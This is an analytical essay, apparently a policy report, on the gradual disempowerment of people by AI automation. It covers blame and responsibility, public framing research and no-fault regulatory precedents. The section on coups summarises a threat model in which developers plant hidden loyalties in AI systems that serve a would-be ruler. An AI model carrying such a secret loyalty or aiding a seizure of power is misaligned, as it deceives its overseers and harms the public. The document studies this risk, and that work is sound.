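A successful company may also become harder to replace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company with a temporary lead could use it to shape regulation and make its power permanent. The company might begin as one of several competitors, when it could fairly claim that others would do the same, and later lose that excuse because it has no competitors left.

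Having few substitutes doesn't make an actor guilty, though. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. If it stopped selling them, AI development would probably slow for years, yet hardly anyone considers ASML a villain. In Feinberg's terms, the test identifies "handles" (causes we can act on to change the outcome), which may not be "stains" (causes that are at fault).

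The test also fails when everyone can pass it at once. If each of five developers can truthfully say that the other four would continue, all five are excused, although together they do all the work. The philosopher Hannah Arendt rejected a similar defence in a much graver setting, the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. She called it the "cog theory", the idea that people who are replaceable parts of a system bear no personal responsibility for what it does. As Beck explains in *Two forms of responsibility* (2020), Arendt accepted that a person's circumstances can reduce blame but denied that the blame can pass to the system. Automating an office is not a crime, so the comparison applies only to the logic of the excuse.

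### Coups, where somebody has to want the outcome

People could also use AI to take power away from the public quickly and on purpose, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a state has always needed many other people to cooperate, including soldiers who might refuse to fire and officials who might leak the plan. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this obstacle for a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company.

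Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those loyalties might stay hidden even after the systems had spread through an army. A small group could also keep exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at planning, weapons design or cyberattacks.

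Institutions that no longer need people's cooperation are vulnerable to both coups and gradual disempowerment, but only a coup requires a culprit who wants power. If the plotter gives up, that coup doesn't happen. Someone else might plot another, but few people have the necessary access, so a plotter is much less certain to be replaced than an insurer is.

Investigators can also look for a culprit of this kind. They can examine a model for hidden loyalties, record what senior staff ask it to do, and require several people to approve sensitive uses. Davidson and colleagues' proposals would support all three measures. Investigators who applied them at the 100 insurers would find nothing wrong.

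A campaigner who borrowed the plotter from the coup story to make gradual disempowerment more vivid would mislead people about the slower process. The two are still connected, because a state that has already replaced most of its soldiers and clerks would be easier to seize. Gradual disempowerment could therefore prepare the way for a coup that nobody had planned when the replacement began.

### Does "no villain" protect companies?

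Critics of structural accounts think that describing a harm without a villain helps the people who profit from it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues draw on two ideas from research on organisations. An accountability sink is a system, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, that absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer for a decision. Rationalised unaccountability is the habit of presenting AI as objective and independent of human influence, which shields the people who chose to use it. They built their framework from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which show that experts recognise these patterns but not how often companies create them on purpose.

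Blame can also fall on users. Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* gives the example of carbon labels for AI products, where users are expected to choose efficient systems while companies continue to build larger ones.

Another criticism is that making a technology is itself a choice. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* takes this point from the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose example was the mechanical tomato harvester. University of California researchers developed it, and it worked so well that by the late 1970s it had eliminated an estimated 32,000 farm jobs in the state. Lawyers for farm workers sued the university for spending public money on machines that benefited large growers, but they lost on appeal. Winner's example also gives some support to the other side, because he didn't think anyone had plotted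 against the workers.

People who defend the structural description usually agree that companies make choices, but they object that punishing one company leaves its competitors' incentives unchanged. *Human empowerment in an AI society* suggests asking why a person who grabs power would succeed, a question about how the system works, instead of dwelling on that person's greed.

This argument can be convenient for a defendant. When eight states sued OpenAI, the company said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Meta made much the same point about teenagers. OpenAI is probably right that the whole industry needs rules, but saying so also draws attention away from what OpenAI itself did.

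A penalty for one company can warn the rest, which weakens the defenders' point about incentives. The effect depends on how likely each company thinks it is to pay. Suppose a firm expects to save $50 million by automating and faces a possible penalty of $100 million. If it puts the chance of paying at 60 per cent, the expected penalty is $60 million and automating no longer makes sense, but at 1 per cent the expected penalty is $1 million and the firm will go ahead.

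For gradual disempowerment, the chance would be close to zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even ordinary AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility for them. The defenders are therefore right about the process as a whole, but the critics have a good case about particular acts within it, such as lobbying against a tax or misleading the public about layoffs.

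### Young on liability and shared responsibility

The philosopher Iris Marion Young offered a way to hold people responsible for a harm without calling them all guilty of it. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) writes that structural injustice exists when the combined actions of people and institutions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or abundant resources. Young was writing about the clothing industry, but the description also fits gradual disempowerment well.

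Her main example was the sweatshop. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, many of which subcontracted the work again. The small factories that ended up doing the work were often close to insolvency and under constant pressure to deliver cheaply. A factory manager who abused workers was plainly to blame, but firing that manager would not have relieved the pressure on the factory.

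Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Someone using it looks back at a harm, finds the agent whose actions caused it fairly directly, and checks whether that agent acted voluntarily and knew what would follow, while treating the surrounding conditions as normal. Young kept this model for cases like that of the abusive manager and added a social connection model for the rest. Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, which they can only do by acting together. Consumers who buy the clothes are responsible in this sense, though they didn't direct the process or intend its results.

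The replacement test belongs to the liability model because it checks whether one agent made the difference. The test doesn't matter in Young's social connection model, where an employer who would lose customers by refusing to automate still has a duty to help change the conditions that cause that loss. Young proposed judging how much each person should do by their power, privilege, interest in change, and ability to act with others. An AI developer has more power than a displaced clerk, the clerk has a stronger interest in change, and a union is already organised to act collectively.

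The philosopher Valentin Beck reports two common complaints about the model. Almost everyone in a global economy is connected to almost everyone else, so connection alone does little to establish who owes what, and Young conceded that her criteria were not precise. The criteria can also conflict. The most powerful participants often gain from the structure, as fossil fuel exporters gain from the structure that causes climate change, so appealing to their interest won't persuade them to change it. AI companies and their investors are in a similar position.

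Beck objects to Young's attempt to separate political responsibility from blame, because someone who has the power to help change an unjust structure but refuses may deserve blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) similarly argues that Young's model plays down the American people's culpability for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war.

The philosopher Maeve McKeown further distinguishes avoidable from deliberate structural injustice, a distinction that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies to the tests developers use to compare AI systems. Structural injustice is avoidable when powerful agents could change the structure but don't, and deliberate when they keep it in place for their own gain. Those agents are morally responsible in both cases. Critics of AI companies can therefore make a more accurate charge than conspiracy. An employer in a crowded market might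 be unable to change anything. A government that could tax automation but doesn't would be responsible for an avoidable injustice, and a company that pays to stop the tax would come close to committing a deliberate one.

This kind of responsibility is hard to put into a headline. A campaigner who says that a company is to blame for opposing a remedy, and that it shares responsibility for the rest with its customers, will probably be more accurate but less memorable than one who says the company is stealing the country.

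### What recasting gains and what it distorts

Naming a culprit can lead to action while legislators are stuck. The eight states sued OpenAI in the same eleven weeks that VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, sees attorneys general as newly willing to move quickly against AI developers, using existing state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The cases may take years and could fail, but they can proceed without a majority in Congress.

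An accusation can also bring out information. The complaints against OpenAI rely on whistleblowers and on the company's admissions about its agents, and a trial could force OpenAI to release internal documents, as tobacco companies had to. Documents showing how companies expected automation to affect employment, or what they spent to influence tax policy, would be valuable evidence about gradual disempowerment even if nobody had broken a law.

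The drawback is that accusers concentrate on harms they can prove. Curi reports that Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused 50 or more deaths, and laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophe by deaths. Such a threshold is sensible for an explosion or an epidemic, but gradual disempowerment could continue for decades without meeting it.

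Blaming the wrong culprit can lead people to support policies that make the harm worse. In the layoff experiments, attributing layoffs to a foreign cause increased support for import restrictions, which at least aimed to protect jobs. Trump's executive order cited the race with China as a reason to attack state AI laws, and fewer rules would let American companies automate faster. Someone worried about losing influence to machines could support that order out of fear of China and so speed up the loss.

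Blaming a culprit also divides people by party. Republican attorneys general brought seven of the eight suits against OpenAI, and Newsroom America contrasts the eight states with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy wants his party to campaign on Trump's closeness to technology billionaires. Each party may come to blame the other for gradual disempowerment, but a tax on automation would probably have to survive several changes of government to be of much use.

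The devil shift makes accusers likely to exaggerate in a long conflict, which carries a further risk. If a campaign says that AI companies planned the public's loss of influence, but the documents show only that they wanted to cut costs, the companies can truthfully deny the plan, and people may then dismiss the accurate part of the warning too.

Even a successful accusation may lead to a settlement that doesn't stop the wider harm. Meta's settlement left most of its business unchanged. OpenAI could pay a similar sum, add protections for children and satisfy every state that sued it, while its customers kept replacing staff with AI.

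## Ways to win action without naming a culprit

Campaigners can seek action on gradual disempowerment without accusing anyone. They can explain how ordinary incentives produce the harm, describe the people it hurts, or ask for rules that bind everyone regardless of fault. Researchers have tested explanations and stories about victims on other harms, including some caused by AI. Governments have used rules that don't depend on fault to address ozone damage and bank failures.

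### Explaining the system

Many Americans see AI as an objective tool made to improve their lives, so when it does harm, they assume somebody misused it. They blame that person rather than the company or market behind the product, and see less need to regulate the industry. The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that tests ways of talking about social problems, calls this thinking "bad actors, not rigged systems" in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

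If FrameWorks is right, people treat structural harms as misuse even before any campaigner or politician describes them that way. The finding may be out of date, because it appears to draw on interviews that FrameWorks published in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and Americans have since heard a lot about AI companies.

FrameWorks recommends that campaigners define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and describe the people who choose the data and use the results. It also recommends saying that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases, presenting AI as an issue of power, and appealing to justice.

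The methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* describes three online surveys of 7,867 American adults in total, run between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read one of 32 short messages, while a control group read none. The first survey (1,557 people) tested definitions and metaphors. The second (2,931) mainly tested appeals to values and visions of a better future, and the third (3,379) tested explanations of bias, human involvement and power. Everyone then answered questions about bias in AI, misconceptions about AI, society's ability to reduce bias, the importance of the issue, and policies such as independent audits. The table gives the effects that FrameWorks published.

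| Message | Belief | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | About −3% in both versions |
| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | Biased AI, or biased generative AI, causes harm | +2.8% to +7.2% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8%, not significant |
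| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6%, marginally significant |

These are modest changes in what people believe, and some may be due to chance. With 32 messages and five groups of questions, FrameWorks could make about 160 comparisons. At its 5 per cent significance threshold, about eight would look significant even if no message had worked, and FrameWorks doesn't mention correcting for this.

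### Does talking about power increase support for regulation?

*Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a FrameWorks Institute toolkit for campaigners, claims that presenting AI as an issue of power "increases support for regulation and oversight". The published survey results don't support this. The surveys included questions about policies, but FrameWorks reports no effect of any message on the answers.

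FrameWorks bases its advice about power mainly on interviews with 50 people in August 2024, who talked about AI before and after reading messages about power or about AI's human impact. The messages about power led people to suggest systemic remedies, such as open data and stricter regulation of the industry, which suggests they understood the messages. But one message had just told them that people could hold corporations accountable, so it isn't surprising that they thought of regulation. FrameWorks also describes no comparison group.

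The third survey included two messages that said outright that the system was rigged, one in favour of the wealthy and the other in favour of big corporations. FrameWorks hasn't reported how either performed. They may have failed, or they may have worked no better than the messages it recommended.

The most useful result for gradual disempowerment comes from the message that combined the echo metaphor with power. In that message, AI echoes the interests of powerful people, but the resulting harm is unintentional. Its readers were more likely than the control group to agree that biased generative AI causes harm. People can apparently accept an account in which power is unequal and nobody means to do damage, at least for a harm they already recognise as wrong.

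All this research concerned bias and related harms, often to Black, Brown and low-income communities. Someone who explains bias can point to a group that a system treats worse than others. In gradual disempowerment nearly everyone loses influence, so the only better-treated group to compare them with may be the owners of AI systems.

FrameWorks recommends adding to the definition of AI that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", which could make gradual disempowerment harder to explain. Interviewees who had feared that AI might take over found this message reassuring, and FrameWorks counts that as a success because people can then concentrate on what they can control. But AI systems don't need to be conscious to replace people at work. The toolkit also suggests telling people that AI "doesn't replace human judgment", which would confuse claims clerks whose employer had just replaced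 their whole department with AI.

Other parts of the advice suit gradual disempowerment better. FrameWorks warns campaigners not to describe AI as an unstoppable force or its harms as inevitable. In Stone's terms, this keeps them from presenting a complex cause as an accident.

### A story with victims and heroes but no villain

Public health research provides better evidence that people will support a remedy without a culprit. In *There's More to the Story*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett (2020) gave 1,975 American adults either one of four stories about childhood obesity, each about 370 words long, or no story.

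Two of the stories were about Cynthia, a mother who struggled to find healthy food for her daughter in an area full of fast food, small shops and junk food advertisements. The other two were about families facing the same difficulties in several Philadelphia neighbourhoods. In every version, a local organisation and the city's health department helped supermarkets and farmers' markets move in, and people's health improved. The stories had victims, heroes and a remedy, but the closest thing to a villain was the neighbourhood's food supply.

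Participants then rated six policies from 1 to 7, including incentives for grocery shops to open in such areas and a ban on advertising junk food to children. Average support was 4.92 among people who had read nothing, 5.22 among those who had read about Cynthia (*d* = 0.23) and 5.13 among those who had read about the neighbourhoods (*d* = 0.16). The difference between the two kinds of story was not significant. Both effects on policy support were small, and they were measured straight after reading.

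Readers of Cynthia's story mentioned outside causes slightly more often than readers of the neighbourhood version did. Skurka and colleagues suspect this was because the story kept connecting her difficulties to her surroundings. They had expected it to make readers think less about outside causes. Two earlier experiments had found that messages about an individual obese child reduced support for policies against obesity, partly because people blamed the child. Readers of Cynthia's story also identified with her more and felt more warmly towards her, and both responses were associated with greater support for the policies.

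A campaigner could use the same method for gradual disempowerment by telling the story of one clerk who loses a job to AI and later can't get an answer from a ministry. The campaigner would have to explain why the employer's competitors were automating too, and why the ministry had less reason to reply. Otherwise, readers might conclude that the clerk should have retrained.

Both kinds of story increased support among Democrats, but only Cynthia's increased it significantly among Republicans. The Republican averages were close, however (4.71 and 4.62, compared with 4.38 for no story), so the difference between the stories may not be real. Rewriting the stories to stress either fairness or loyalty to family made no difference in either party.

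The experiment has limits as a guide to AI. Its participants were 58 years old on average, and more than nine in ten were white. None read a version with a villain, so a story that accused a fast-food company might have done better or worse. Cynthia's story also ended well because the remedy worked, and a campaigner against gradual disempowerment has no comparable success to describe.

### Starting with jobs and children

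Campaigners can also begin with the harms people already worry about and leave the larger process until later. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) proposes this strategy for AI risk in general. It argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate the danger to their own lives. It therefore recommends that campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

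The proposal draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. But respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people pay attention to AI mainly as part of other worries.

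An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message about jobs could win every comparison and still not get anyone to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. They were treating automation as a condition, and a campaign that only made them more worried might not change that.

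The test also gave little support to one part of the proposal. Messages about mental health were among the less persuasive, although largely because one message about an AI therapist was badly received. The test had no separate theme for relationships and covered them only to the extent that the messages about children did.

Gradual disempowerment wasn't one of the six themes either. Its early stages would fall under jobs, the most successful theme, but its outcome is distant and spread over everyone, much like the existential risks that did worst. A campaigner would probably get more attention by starting with the job losses.

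People can still supply a culprit when a story leaves one out. A focus group member from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" saw only dollar signs in AI. In the five-country survey, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did.

The paper's clearest sign of public attention also involved an accused company. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports of suicides linked to chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI. The reports gave readers both a victim they could picture and a company to blame, so we can't tell from the rise in searches which mattered more.

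### From everyday harms to structural remedies

Trippenbach and colleagues hope concern about everyday harms will lead to broader regulation. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply grew into a lasting political agenda. Public anger about suicides, for instance, could lead to laws that require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose liability for harm, and protect whistleblowers. Governments could then use the same laws and expertise against more catastrophic dangers.

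They did not test this part of the argument, and they describe the environmental comparison as a heuristic, not a prediction. They also warn that legislators might stop at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots, or that the industry might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. Meta's 2026 settlement, which restricted teenagers' use of its platforms but left most of the business unchanged, suggests that the first fear is realistic.

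The strategy has a further difficulty with gradual disempowerment, because employers can replace staff even with safe AI systems. A law prompted by suicides linked to chatbots could help prevent a catastrophe caused by a malfunctioning system without affecting wages, tax revenue or the state's reasons to listen to its citizens.

A campaign about jobs is more likely to address the structural problem, because a tax on automation could both support displaced workers and replace lost revenue. But workers who receive that money would depend even more on the state, so the campaign would also have to ask for influence, perhaps through a legal right for citizens to have a person decide their case. People who joined to protect their wages might not see why that mattered, so campaigners would have to explain the connection from the start.

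### The ozone treaty

Governments can also impose duties without deciding who was at fault, as American states did with workers' compensation. The international treaty to protect the ozone layer is probably the most successful example. Such duties fit Young's idea that everyone who helps sustain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs had replaced poisonous and flammable refrigerants, and their inventors did not suspect that they might damage the atmosphere. In Stone's terms, the harm was at first inadvertent.

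After 1974, campaigners had possible culprits. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the evidence for years, and the industry lobbied against controls. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of these products in 1978. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the federal government in 1984 for failing to do more.

The treaty that followed, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, which removed much of the advantage of staying out. It didn't punish any company for the damage. Governments later agreed to stop producing CFCs altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists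 expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986. It expected further American rules and preferred rules that would also bind its foreign competitors, and it could hope to sell the substitutes. Meta has a similar interest in making its rivals accept the same restrictions on teenagers.

The timing of action on ozone is encouraging for people who want governments to act on a forecast. The United States banned CFC spray cans based on theory and laboratory work, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In March 1985, governments signed a first treaty, which committed them to cooperate but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But binding international cuts came only after that discovery, and people could easily understand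 the threat of skin cancer.

Gradual disempowerment would be harder to control by treaty than CFCs were. A small number of companies made CFCs, and a refrigerator works just as well with another gas. AI is useful largely because it can do human work, which is also what makes people less necessary to institutions. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries without limits on AI would gain an advantage. Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol would do less to solve that problem for AI, because customs officers could stop a shipment of CFCs, but a company can buy AI services from abroad over the internet.

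### Bank regulation after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis had many culprits. Lenders gave mortgages to people who were unlikely to repay them, banks sold investments built on those mortgages, credit-rating agencies declared many of the investments safe, and regulators allowed it. American prosecutors convicted very few senior bankers, but governments still changed the rules for the whole industry.

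The main international agreement, Basel III, dates from 2010. It raised the ordinary shareholders' capital that banks should hold from 2 to 7 per cent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets needs $7 billion of its shareholders' money to absorb losses, up from $2 billion. Careful and reckless banks have to meet the same standard.

The largest banks must hold still more capital. Regulators set the extra amount with a score based on a bank's size, complexity, international business, links to other institutions, and how hard its services would be to replace. The replacement test for culprits also concerns substitutes, but regulators use this score to set a duty, not to assign blame. They only need to judge how much damage a bank's failure would do, not whether the bank did anything wrong.

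Public anger at particular banks still helped reformers. In April 2010, while the Senate was considering what became the Dodd-Frank Act, the American securities regulator accused Goldman Sachs of fraud. Supporters of the bill used the case to argue for it. Goldman settled for $550 million on 15 July, the day the Senate gave the bill final approval. Among other things, the Act required large banks to undergo regular stress tests and to plan for their own orderly collapse.

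The rules became easier to weaken once public attention moved on. In 2018 Congress relaxed supervision for many medium-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. A tax on AI revenue would face the same risk, and by then the companies that wanted to repeal it might have much more money for lobbying.

Neither case is a pure example of action without a culprit, because DuPont and Goldman Sachs both faced accusations. Both reforms also followed an alarming discovery or event. But legislators and negotiators used the pressure to write rules that applied to everyone, so the remedy didn't depend on proving that a particular company had caused the harm. Of the ways to avoid naming a culprit, no-fault duties have the strongest record of adopted measures, but they are often technical, like bank capital requirements, and do little to attract attention by themselves.

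An equivalent for gradual disempowerment might require every company above a certain size to report how many jobs it had automated and to pay a tax on its AI revenue. Companies that had replaced more human work would pay more, whatever their reasons. Governments could accept duties too, such as keeping people in charge of decisions about benefits or policing. Legislators could justify these measures with a complex causal story, because they wouldn't have to decide who was at fault.

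### Official responses in 2025 and 2026

Gradual disempowerment has begun to reach a general audience. In October 2026, Americans could read about it in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, which quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". The article is only weak evidence of public interest, because its title presents the scenario as unfamiliar to most readers and a non-profit that supports journalism about AI funds the reporter's fellowship.

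The most prominent recent proposal for human control of AI came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November 2026. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on a core principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

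- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham warned about AI that improves itself without human direction, but he accused no company. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to be open about what they knew, and offered them the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. In The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute gives a technical reason for concern: current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems.

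Burnham's proposal shows that a head of government can put AI on the international agenda without naming a villain. But it is about people's control over AI systems, while gradual disempowerment is about their influence over institutions. An insurer whose AI handled every claim exactly as the managers wanted would comply with the first guardrail, even if the clerks had lost their jobs and the state had lost the taxes they paid. Burnham came closer to the subject when he said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, but Kulveit and colleagues question whether governments would keep serving the public once they no longer depended on it.

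The same announcement also dealt with a harm that has a culprit. Burnham suspected that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, and promised to pass a bill that would make essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours or face fines. The compact is only an aim so far. This is weak evidence that harms with a culprit get firmer responses, because the cybersecurity bill was already in Parliament before the attack and a treaty among the G20 countries would take longer anyway.

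The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also argues, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm, a test that doesn't depend on who meant it. The committee objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. Its concerns were discrimination, invasions of privacy and people who can't get redress. For lost tax revenue, the finance ministry may be best able to prevent the harm, so the same principle would put much of the duty on the government itself.

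An earlier treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, comes closer to addressing the political part of gradual disempowerment. It opened for signature in September 2024 and commits its members to measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions. This wording fits a case where somebody uses AI against an election or a court. It less clearly applies to a government that keeps its elections and courts but pays less attention to what voters want because its revenue comes from AI companies.
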